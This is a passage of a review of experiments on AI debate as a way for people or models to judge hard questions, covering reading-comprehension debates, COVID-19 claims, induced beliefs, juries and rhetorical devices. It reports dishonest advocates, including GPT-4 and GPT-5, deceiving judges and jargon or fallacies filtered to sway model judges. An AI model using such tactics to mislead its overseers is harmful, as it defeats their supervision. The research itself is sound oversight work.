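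The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After reading the question and the two answers, they had 90 seconds with the whole story, the arguments and the excerpts, and then 30 seconds to choose an answer. For comparison, they judged other questions with the story and the excerpts but no arguments, and others with the story alone. The opposing writers had chosen the excerpts, so the condition with excerpts but no arguments tests how useful the advocates' evidence was without their arguments.

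Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately according to how they had picked the wrong answer:

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The excerpts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, which the researchers treat as no clear effect rather than proof of harm.

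Lack of time is one possible explanation. Two arguments and five excerpts of the maximum length total roughly 400 words, which would take about 90 seconds to read and leave no time to check anything. Yet half the judges who had arguments answered within 57 seconds, and changing the limit between 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in pilot rounds. The researchers concede that even 120 seconds may have been too short.

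The judges were also influenced by features unrelated to whether an answer was correct. Every ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and every extra excerpt added 4.2 points, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than the others. Of 91 judges surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as misleading. These judges were as accurate as the rest.

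Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently. Neither argument rebutted the other, and rebuttal is the part of a debate that should expose a false claim.

### Adding a rebuttal

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested that explanation in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers read the existing arguments and wrote rebuttals to them. In one example, the question is what an alien ship cares about most. The wrong answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters, and the rebuttal is that bounty hunters never appear in the story. A judge with access to the story could check that with a word search.

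The researchers also improved the judging by recruiting 32 freelancers, keeping the 16 who did best in a pilot, and allowing five minutes for each judgement. Judges ruled once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals. In the comparison condition, they saw the excerpts in the same two stages but no arguments. Judges could also abstain, and the payments made abstaining the better choice unless they were at least 60% sure.

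| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening excerpts only | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Opening excerpts and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| All excerpts, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| All excerpts, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |

The rebuttals did not improve accuracy. The researchers then changed the payments so that judges earned more by abstaining unless they were 75% sure. Correct verdicts then rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after the rebuttals, but they also rose from 63.3% to 66.7% among judges who saw only excerpts. More evidence and a second look explain most of the rise after the rebuttals. Under these payments the arguments were no longer associated with more wrong verdicts, and the arguments had no statistically significant effect under either payment scheme.

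Poor writing is an unlikely cause. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and each type averaged above 7 out of 10. About nine in ten of the rebuttals clearly answered the opposing argument. The type of question may matter more. If the story settles the answer, the advocate for the wrong one has to mislead, and an opponent can show this. But both answers to a question about a story's mood may be defensible, in which case the opponent has no falsehood to expose.

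### Debaters who answer each other and the judge

Michael and colleagues changed nearly every part of the experimental design at once. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of the university's debate team and six of the researchers, who took turns as advocates and judges on different stories. The judge never saw the story but had unlimited time. After simultaneous opening statements, the advocates spoke in turn for as many rounds as the judge wanted, and the judge could question them between rounds. Each speech could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. The researchers used only hard questions that every careful reader had answered the same way, and left out those that a sentence or two of the story could settle.

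They also ran sessions in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, replaced the human advocates. People judged all the sessions.

| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters |

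The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), with a rough 95% interval from about zero to 21 points. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates. When regular feedback sessions started, the participants were experienced at debates but still learning to handle consultancies, which probably favoured debate. Adjusting for which judges took part leaves the result barely significant (p = 0.049) but does not account for this difference in practice.

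One of their transcripts, which they picked as an illustration, shows how a debate can correct a judge. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans, and the judge must decide why. The correct answer is that he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats, not that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability, complaining that the honest advocate had not mentioned weapons. The advocate pointed out that the quotation had mentioned them, and the judge shifted to 60% for the correct answer.

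The judge then asked the dishonest advocate for the full text of the weapons sale. The advocate supplied part of it, including a line in which Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice. The honest advocate quoted a later scene in which he leaves that invoice in a stolen car. The judge ended up assigning 99% to the correct answer and remarked that the other side had not disputed any of this. In a consultancy on the same question, where the only advocate defended the wrong answer, the judge chose that answer.

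Human consultants who had to defend a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the correct answer (74%) than when it argued for a wrong one, perhaps because catching it in a clumsy lie was stronger evidence than failing to catch it in one. Much of the good result for GPT-4 consultancy therefore comes from GPT-4 being bad at defending wrong answers.

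Replacing GPT-4 with human advocates raised judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy, as supporters of debate would predict. But neither change is statistically significant, and GPT-4's training for honesty may account for part of the difference in consultancy. In debates, 35% of the material GPT-4 quoted had already been quoted.

Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Judges of human consultancies averaged $-1.24$ under the scoring rule, and the penalty for extra rounds lowered that average by at most about 0.2. They were right three times out of four, but their wrong verdicts were so confident that they would have scored slightly better by answering 50% at the start, which scores $-1$. In human debates the average was $-0.89$, although even there verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

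### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of every wrong verdict in the human sessions, often finding more than one. Each format had only about 25 errors, so a single error changes a percentage by about four points.

| Cause | Share of consultancy errors | Share of debate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | n/a |
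| Honest advocate left important evidence unused | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest advocate | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest advocate played on a false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |
| Question or official answer was faulty | 4% | 13% |
| Rhetoric or style won the judge over | 8% | 8% |

The researchers find the debate column encouraging. More skilled advocates should leave less evidence unused, and requiring a second round would prevent some hasty verdicts. Better advocates would help less when a judge overlooks a clear argument, and a more skilled dishonest advocate would be better at exploiting false intuitions. The researchers accept that dishonest advocates would improve too, and that those in their experiment may have missed strategies that would have worked.

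Rhetoric appears in only 8% of the errors, but that figure depends on the labellers recognising it. When clever framing sways a judge, the transcript may look as if the judge was misled by intuition or failed to notice something.

### What differed between the studies

| | Single-turn, 2022 | Two-turn, 2022 | Michael and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for 5 minutes per judgement | Quotations only |
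| Exchange | Separate arguments | One rebuttal to each argument | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
| Judge's questions | No | No | Yes |
| Advocates | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The debaters themselves |
| Compared with | The same excerpts without arguments | The same excerpts without arguments | A single advocate |

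The last row largely explains why the results look contradictory. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the excerpts that both sides chose, while the 2023 study tested whether a second advocate helps a judge who already has one. A second advocate can help even if arguments add nothing to the excerpts. If the single-turn study had compared its full condition only with the bare story, it would have reported a gain of 1 to 5 points.

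No experiment isolated the other differences, and absolute accuracies from the two designs are not comparable. Access to the story may matter most, because judges who can skim the text have a reason to ignore the advocates, on whom judges who see only quotations depend. Judges with access still had room to improve, since they were right about 75% of the time and careful readers reach about 90%. Comparing judges' accuracy on the same debates with and without the story on screen would test this explanation.

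Michael and colleagues also credit the judge's questions and the debates' open-ended length, because an advocate who may face another round has a reason not to lie. Later work suggests that neither is essential when the advocates are models, though human advocates might behave differently. In the main debates of Khan and colleagues, which had three rounds and no questions from the judge, people still did better than with consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues found that their judge model was equally accurate after one turn and after two.

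The evidence is mixed on whether the arguments help more skilled judges. In the two-turn study, they were not useful even to the better half of the judges. In the 2023 study, the top half of the judges were right in at least 90% of their human debates, and the best two made no mistakes in 36. Those judges had also worked as advocates, learned the correct answer after each debate and discussed failures as a group, so the study can't show which of these helped. It also can't show whether the top scorers were partly lucky.

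### Finding the evidence or weighing the arguments

A judge who cannot read the story may answer correctly because an advocate quoted the lines that matter, or because the judge could tell the good argument from the bad one. Experiments that hide the text do not separate these two explanations. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* claims that hiding the source "forces the judge to decide solely based on the quality of the arguments", but the judge also sees verified quotations, which may be enough to settle the question.

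A simple model shows how far retrieval alone could go. Suppose that 68% of questions have one decisive line, which the honest advocate always finds and the judge always understands. On the remaining questions, the judge tosses a coin. In debate the judge is right

$$0.68 + \frac{0.32}{2} = 84\%$$

of the time. An honest consultant gives the same 84%. A dishonest consultant never shows the line, so the judge is right 50% of the time, and the average for consultancy is 67%. This judge never weighs one argument against another, yet debate wins by 17 points, more than the 10 that Michael and colleagues observed. Their accuracy figures therefore cannot show that judges were telling good arguments from bad.

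Other evidence also points to retrieval. In the single-turn study, the excerpts produced the whole gain. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) used no arguments. Each answer to a school reading question had its own software agent, which could only pick sentences from the passage. When people saw sentences chosen for every answer, they could answer accurately after reading about a fifth of the passage. People shown no sentences chose the right answer 53% of the time and a particular wrong answer 16% of the time. Showing them a single sentence picked to support one of those answers raised these figures to 75% and 31%. The agents could make wrong answers more attractive too, but right answers were easier to support.

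It is less certain how many QuALITY questions can be answered from a few lines of the text. Pang and colleagues gave models about 300 words of each text, selected for their similarity to the correct answer, and the best model reached 78.3% accuracy. They concluded that the questions require reasoning over the whole text, but the errors may instead reflect the weak reading comprehension of 2021 models. *L-Eval* (2023), a set of tests for models that read long documents, reports that extracted paragraphs are enough for most of the questions. The human debates support this, since judges reached 84% accuracy after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story, or roughly 170 words.

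Retrieval probably explains only part of debate's advantage. Consultants quoted more than debaters did, revealing 5.8% of the story on average, but their judges still did worse, partly because dishonest consultants quote the wrong lines. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. The judge of "The Cool War" reasoned this way about the invoice, and could not have done so from quotations alone. Judges also differ in how they use evidence. Liu and colleagues later found that judges who relied on physical evidence did far better in one detective story but not in another.

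To separate the two effects, an experimenter could hide the story from all the judges, show some the full debate, and show others only the quotations that both sides chose. The pilot for the two-turn study had this design, with 32 judges who ruled twice before they could open the story, seeing either the arguments and excerpts or the excerpts alone. But Parrish and colleagues used the pilot to select judges and set the time limit, and did not report accuracy for that comparison.

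If debate's main benefit is retrieval, it should help with long documents, large codebases and other material that a supervisor could understand but has no time to read. It would help less when the judge can already see everything, or when the judge starts with a firm opinion, as judges did in the experiments by Carro and colleagues but not in the hidden-story experiments.

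## Experiments with judges who already hold a belief

A judge who already holds a belief may be right after a debate without having learned anything from it. Asking for a verdict both before and after removes only part of this problem, because the change in accuracy also depends on how many judges start out right. Call that share $a$. If a fraction $c$ of the initially wrong judges switch answers (and so are corrected) and a fraction $m$ of the initially right ones switch (and so are misled), accuracy changes by

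$$(1-a)\,c - a\,m$$

Suppose 40% of judges switch sides whether they started out right or wrong, so $c = m = 0.4$. In a group where 20% start out right, 44% end up right, and in a group where 80% start out right, 56% do. A rise in accuracy among judges who began with a false belief is therefore weak evidence that the arguments corrected them. Comparing $c$ with $m$ is more informative, because judges who respond to the truth should switch more often when they are wrong than when they are right.

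### COVID-19 claims

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The advocates were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, given reference sources to cite. Each session had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

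| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy, in which judges hear a single advocate, made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The lead among sceptics is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The paper's abstract gives these leads as the improvements for the two groups, which wrongly suggests that debate helped mainstream judges three times as much.

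The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as the others. A person's general view of COVID-19 did not predict their answers well, since someone who believes in masks may still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The experiment included people with opposing views, but neither group started out mostly wrong.

Rahman and colleagues also report how often judges switched, according to their initial confidence:

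| Initial confidence | Wrong judges corrected, debate | Wrong judges corrected, consultancy | Right judges misled, debate | Right judges misled, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| 40–70% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Over 70% | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Debate and consultancy corrected judges who started out wrong about equally often, and none of the differences is significant. But debate misled far fewer of the judges who started out right. When a lone consultant argued for a false answer to a judge who had started with the true one, the consultant persuaded the judge in about half of the sessions. In a debate, that judge would also have heard the case for the true answer.

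Even after a debate, judges reached the wrong verdict three times in ten. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Their Brier scores averaged 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower is better, and a judge who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The same 68 people supplied all 896 sessions, about 13 each, so the data contain far fewer independent judges than sessions.

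In a second study, Rahman and colleagues used AI judges. They instructed some to adopt a human judge's demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates. AI judges without a persona were right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. The researchers suggest that persona-based judges could help supervise advanced models. However, the language models may have already learned the facts about COVID-19 in training. The researchers tested claims about climate change only with AI judges, so their evidence on people is limited to COVID-19.

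### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have only a vague opinion, such as exascale computing and nuclear fusion. For each of ten topics, they wrote a true and a false general belief and ten pairs of specific statements. One false belief is that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. People who hold it should more readily accept that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s than that it banned such flights. Before any argument, people's answers about the specific statements matched their general belief 67% of the time.

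Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific statements in three speeches each of up to 100 words, with no source text to quote. Each person judged only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier sessions how the advocates behaved.

Of the 92 people who judged a debate, 38 started with the right answer and 53 finished with it, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 who judged a consultancy, the number fell from 41 to 39. The published percentages give these counts of people who switched:

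| | Initially wrong judges corrected | Initially right judges misled |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The lone consultant corrected judges who started out wrong at least as often as the debate did, although the paper's title is about people correcting their judgements. The consultant also misled judges who started out right as often as it corrected those who started out wrong. As in the COVID-19 experiment, adding a second advocate mainly kept people who were right from changing their minds.

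The p-value alone makes the result look more secure than it is. An accuracy of 57.6% among 92 people is not clearly better than chance. The debate judges also happened to start with accuracy ten points lower than the consultancy judges, which left them more room to improve. The two groups' final accuracies differ by nine points (rough 95% interval −6 to 24). Their changes in accuracy differ by more, 19 points, but the interval is about 2 to 36 before any correction for multiple tests.

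Among people with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% after a debate. The same rise would occur if 40% of them switched answers at random, whether or not they were right. Those who were wrong may have been more likely to switch, since 13 of 36 did, compared with 2 of the 9 who were right, but these numbers are too small to tell. Neither belief group's change is statistically significant after correction.

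In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Someone who had read about the American ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed their general belief, they should have done better on the new question. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original questions and 58.4% (interval 49% to 67%) on the new ones, so it is unclear whether corrections carry over.

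Judges' confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, while their accuracy fell slightly, and from 58 to 68 after debate. Very confident verdicts were more reliable. When Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts of everyone who had judged a debate in the single-judge and group-discussion conditions, 61% were right. Only 28% of these verdicts were given with a confidence of at least 85, but 75% of those were right.

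The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. One belief they treated as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ.

The 16-point gain is more than twice what Rahman and colleagues found, probably because these judges started at 41% and theirs started at 63%. The COVID-19 judges still finished about 12 points higher. They could question the advocates and see cited sources, and they had lived through the events under discussion, but neither study shows which of these differences mattered.

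### Models told what to believe

Language models already knew most of the answers to these questions, so Carro and colleagues gave some model judges a false belief to make them start out wrong. They mainly did this with an instruction that stated the general belief and told the model to answer authentically from that perspective, but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The models' answers then matched the assigned belief 87% of the time.

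With three small open models, the researchers also altered the computation directly. They had a model answer science questions in the role of someone likely to hold the belief, such as a sceptic with a lifelong fear of flying. They then averaged its activations (the numbers passed between its layers) and subtracted the average for its normal answers. This gave a direction $v$, scaled to length one, that represents the role. Whenever the activations $x$ pointed too little in that direction during judging, the researchers adjusted them:

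$$x \leftarrow x + v \cdot \max(\tau - \langle x, v\rangle,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle x, v\rangle$ measures how far the activations point along $v$, and $\tau$ is the minimum the researchers allowed. The adjustment worked poorly by itself. The models' answers matched the intended belief only 58% of the time, and the adjustment damaged one model's knowledge even when the belief was true.

The larger models' accuracy before and after a debate was as follows:

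| Judge | No belief given | Given the true belief | Given the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

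Without an induced belief, only GPT-5.2's gain is statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after debates (p = 0.068) and after consultancies, where it fell from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves people's accuracy more reliably than it improves models'. But every model in the table was still far more accurate after a debate than the people were, so any of them would have been a better judge on these questions if only accuracy mattered.

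Debate had a stranger effect on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 when they had an induced belief. It moved their answers further towards that belief, which made them more accurate when the belief was true and less accurate when it was false. The two effects almost cancelled out, and Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy fell only from 52.3% to 50.8%.

The setup of the debates probably explains this, though the study did not test it. Before the debate, a model told that supersonic aircraft don't exist must work out which statement about American policy fits that belief, and sometimes it chooses the wrong one. The researchers required each advocate to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so the debate shows the model which statement fits its own. A model that is mainly trying to stay in character can then do so more consistently. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy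 fell from 92% to 75% with true beliefs and rose from 11% to 21% with false ones. In half of those sessions, the model heard only the case against its assigned belief, and it often accepted that case.

The experiment may partly measure how models resolve the conflict between instructions to keep a belief and to be open to argument. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Instructing the models to keep a belief also makes their results hard to compare with the human results, because nobody instructed the people to hold theirs.

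The COVID-19 study seems to contradict these results, since its persona-based judges were more accurate than both people and ordinary AI judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that the strength of the induced beliefs may explain this, because the beliefs they induced largely overrode the models' prior knowledge.

The small open models tended to favor whichever argument appeared first. With no induced belief, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true side's argument appeared first and 42% when it appeared second. The figures for Google's Gemma-3-4B were 68% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 did not show this bias when the researchers tested it with induced beliefs. Most of the small models' loss of accuracy after debates came from sessions in which the false side's argument appeared first.

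### Juries

The theoretical case for a jury assumes that its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues simulated juries by taking 216 people who had judged debates alone and sorting them afterwards into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. A majority vote gave the right answer in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a difference of two groups each time. The gain from before to after the debate has a corrected p-value of 0.028 under both methods.

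Much of the extra gain arises because a majority vote magnifies the individual judges' tendency to be right or wrong. If each of three independent judges is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$p^2(3 - 2p)$$

If individual judges improve from 45% to 58% accuracy, their majority vote improves from about 43% to 62%, a gain of 19 points instead of 13. The individuals in these groups did have a net gain of 13 points. Voting therefore made the debate's effect look larger, partly because it made the groups less accurate than their members at the start. Voting still helped at the end, but the juries were right only 65% of the time, give or take 11 points.

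Discussing the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In another condition, 127 people judged a debate alone and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not a significant change.

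The researchers tested forced agreement only on panels of models. Each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two with one belief and one with the other, and each belief had the majority in half the panels. The models mostly answered as they had been told, so accuracy had to start near 50%. Accuracy was 53.8% when the panels voted after the debate and 50.0% when they discussed it without having to agree. When the panels had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022).

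That fall depends partly on the scoring. About 16 of the 386 panels never agreed, and the researchers counted these as wrong. Only 24 panels went from a correct majority to a wrong or missing verdict, so failure to agree could account for most of them. The finding is a reason not to force consensus, since a panel without a verdict is of little use, but it is weaker evidence that seeking consensus leads panels to the wrong verdict.

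Judges in the minority after the debate often gave way to the majority. In panels that had to agree, 54% of them switched during the discussion, compared with 5% of the majority. When panels did not have to agree, Carro and colleagues compared minorities with a true induced belief and minorities with a false one:

| Panel | Minority judges with the true belief who switched | Minority judges with the false belief who switched |
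|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones, but the difference was not significant after correction. One suggested explanation is that false positions are more persuasive in this setting, which would be a problem for debate. Another is that models given a false belief hold on to it more firmly.

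The reversal in mixed panels of seven is much better supported (p < 0.001). Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% but made no significant difference to panels of seven identical judges. The mixed panels combined five different models with various invented demographic profiles, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped. The researchers did not test voting with mixed panels. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven had no reliable benefit.

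### Whether truth persuades better in conversation

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured the truth advantage of a single advisor with no opponent. People answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an advisor instructed to argue for a particular answer. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

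The first experiment tested the truth advantage on questions people were unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%. The model won people over in 76% of conversations when it argued for the true answer and 82% when it argued for the false one, a difference well within chance. The second experiment also found no truth advantage on such questions.

True answers were more persuasive than false ones when people started out confident. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the person, drawn from all four experiments. The model persuaded people 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% when it was false (p = 0.011). In their statistical model, this gap was about 1 point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The gap arose mainly because confident people who were right were harder to persuade than unsure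 people, while confident people who were wrong were almost as easy to persuade. Confidence alone does not show who is right, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

The advantage also seems to require a conversation. In the third experiment, some people saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct. They accepted it 25% of the time when it was true and 32% when it was false. In conversations, the figures were 81% and 48%. Explaining a false answer and responding to questions apparently exposes some of its weaknesses, even without an opponent.

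In the fourth experiment, people were about 90% confident in their answers on average. Human advisors persuaded them in 65% of conversations when defending the truth and 33% when defending a falsehood (p = 0.001). For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63% (p = 0.06). GPT-5 was more persuasive in both cases. The gap between its success with truths and with falsehoods looks smaller than the gap for humans, but the experiment had too few conversations to show that the two gaps differ (p = 0.27).

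Some of the human truth advantage may reflect discomfort with lying. When human advisors had to argue against their own original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their original answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. A model that follows its instructions well does not have this difficulty. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false position mid-conversation, but GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. Without the GPT-4.5 cases, the pooled truth advantage is no longer quite significant (p = 0.053).

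People who could spot some of an advisor's false claims did not become more wary of it. In the third experiment, one group talked to a model that had argued for the wrong answer in all four previous conversations. If the researchers had told them the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded them on the fifth question 21% of the time. Without that feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, which is not significantly different from the 38% for a model that had always been right.

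The studies of debate suggest, by contrast, that it helps less confident judges more. For the COVID-19 judges, the gap after debate between the share of wrong judges corrected and the share of right judges misled was about 50 points among those with low initial confidence and 20 points among the most confident. After consultancy, the gap was 11 to 15 points at every confidence level. Carro and colleagues also found slightly larger gains from debate among less confident judges, but the difference was not significant.

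These results are compatible if an unsure judge lacks the knowledge to recognize a false argument and an opposing advocate can supply that knowledge. A second advocate would then help most when the judge knows little about the question, which is also when a single advisor is most dangerous. Jones and colleagues suggest running debates on questions like theirs, which would test this explanation directly.

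## Experiments that change the framing or the sources of an argument

In the experiments on prior belief, the advocates chose their own words and evidence, so a judge who reached the wrong answer may have lacked a fact or been misled by how an advocate presented the case. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the evidence fixed and rewriting how one side presents it, or by keeping a claim fixed and changing who appears to support it. If the verdicts then change, the difference in presentation caused the change.

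### Rewriting one side of a detective debate

Liu and colleagues used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers had often suspected that person. Each side described the case, made its accusation and rebutted the other side's. Neither could invent facts. The people who judged the debates never saw the stories.

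For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 altered versions, for a total of 68 debates. Each altered version used one of four rhetorical devices in one side's speeches and kept the opening descriptions and the other side's speeches the same. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra $0.50 for picking the side that accused the real culprit. Of these people, 72 judged a plain debate.

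Liu and colleagues combined these verdicts in their regression on $X$, the signed variable that marks which side used a device. They estimated $\alpha = 0.448$ and $\beta = 0.366$, so the probability that a judge picks side A is

$$\sigma(0.448 + 0.366) = 69.3\%$$

when side A uses the device and

$$\sigma(0.448 - 0.366) = 52.0\%$$

when side B uses it. The gap is about 17 points, but it counts the device twice, since moving it from B to A takes help from one side and gives it to the other. Half the gap, 8.6 points, is the average benefit of using a device (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

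| Device | What changes in the argument | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | One early fact becomes the yardstick for everything after it | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | The reasoning contains a flaw, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Ordinary facts appear in legal or forensic vocabulary | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
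| Verbosity | The argument is longer and includes an extra reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The evidence supports an effect of the four devices as a group, but no single device had a statistically significant effect. Only about 75 people judged each one, too few to detect a shift of this size reliably, and the four estimates do not differ significantly from one another.

Comparing accuracy in plain and altered debates would not have revealed this effect. Judges were right between 51% and 52% of the time in both, because the devices helped the advocate accusing the culprit as often as the one accusing an innocent suspect. The published figures imply that judges were right roughly 60% of the time when the true side used the device and 43% when the false side did, if the two groups of judges were about equal in size. An advocate in training would therefore gain from using the device whichever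 answer it had to defend.

The regression assumes that a device helps both sides equally, but comparison with the plain debates casts some doubt on that. Side A, which always spoke first, won 71% of the plain debates and 67% of the debates in which it used a device, so it gained nothing. Side B's share rose from 29% to 50% when it used one. Perhaps side A already had most of the votes it could win. Only 72 judges judged plain debates, though, so chance could explain much of the difference.

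### Four stories and a filter

The interval around the 8.6 points reflects the uncertainty from sampling people but not from using only four stories, which differed greatly in difficulty. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% in a story about a missing quarterback to 29% in one about a missing briefcase. Four different stories might have produced a noticeably larger or smaller shift.

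Liu and colleagues also filtered the debates. Six language models judged each altered version, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the device and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of devices that had already worked on a model, and unscreened jargon or padding would probably have less effect. This makes the result a poor guide to ordinary writing. It is a more reasonable guide to writing under pressure to persuade, because training an advocate to win verdicts would filter more strongly, keeping whatever works on the judge over many more attempts.

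Some of the filtered debates had large effects on recent models. In a story about a missing school trophy, five of the six models chose the culprit after the plain debate. After one jargon-filled version of the innocent suspect's accusation, none of the six did. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. This is an extreme case from a set the researchers selected for its effect on models, so it shows only that such a reversal is possible.

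The verbosity estimate is the largest of the four, but also the hardest to call a bias. The longer arguments included an additional reason with its own facts, and a sensible judge might give that reason some weight. A cleaner test would lengthen an argument without adding reasons or facts.

### Noticing the device

After the verdict, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed biased arguing. Of those who read an altered debate, 55% said they had, compared with 49% of those who read a plain debate. Only 88 of the 297 people who read an altered debate, or 30%, correctly named the side using a device, and only 11% identified the device.

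People who correctly identified the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = 0.014). Noticing a device may protect a judge from it. But people were asked which side was biased after they gave their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

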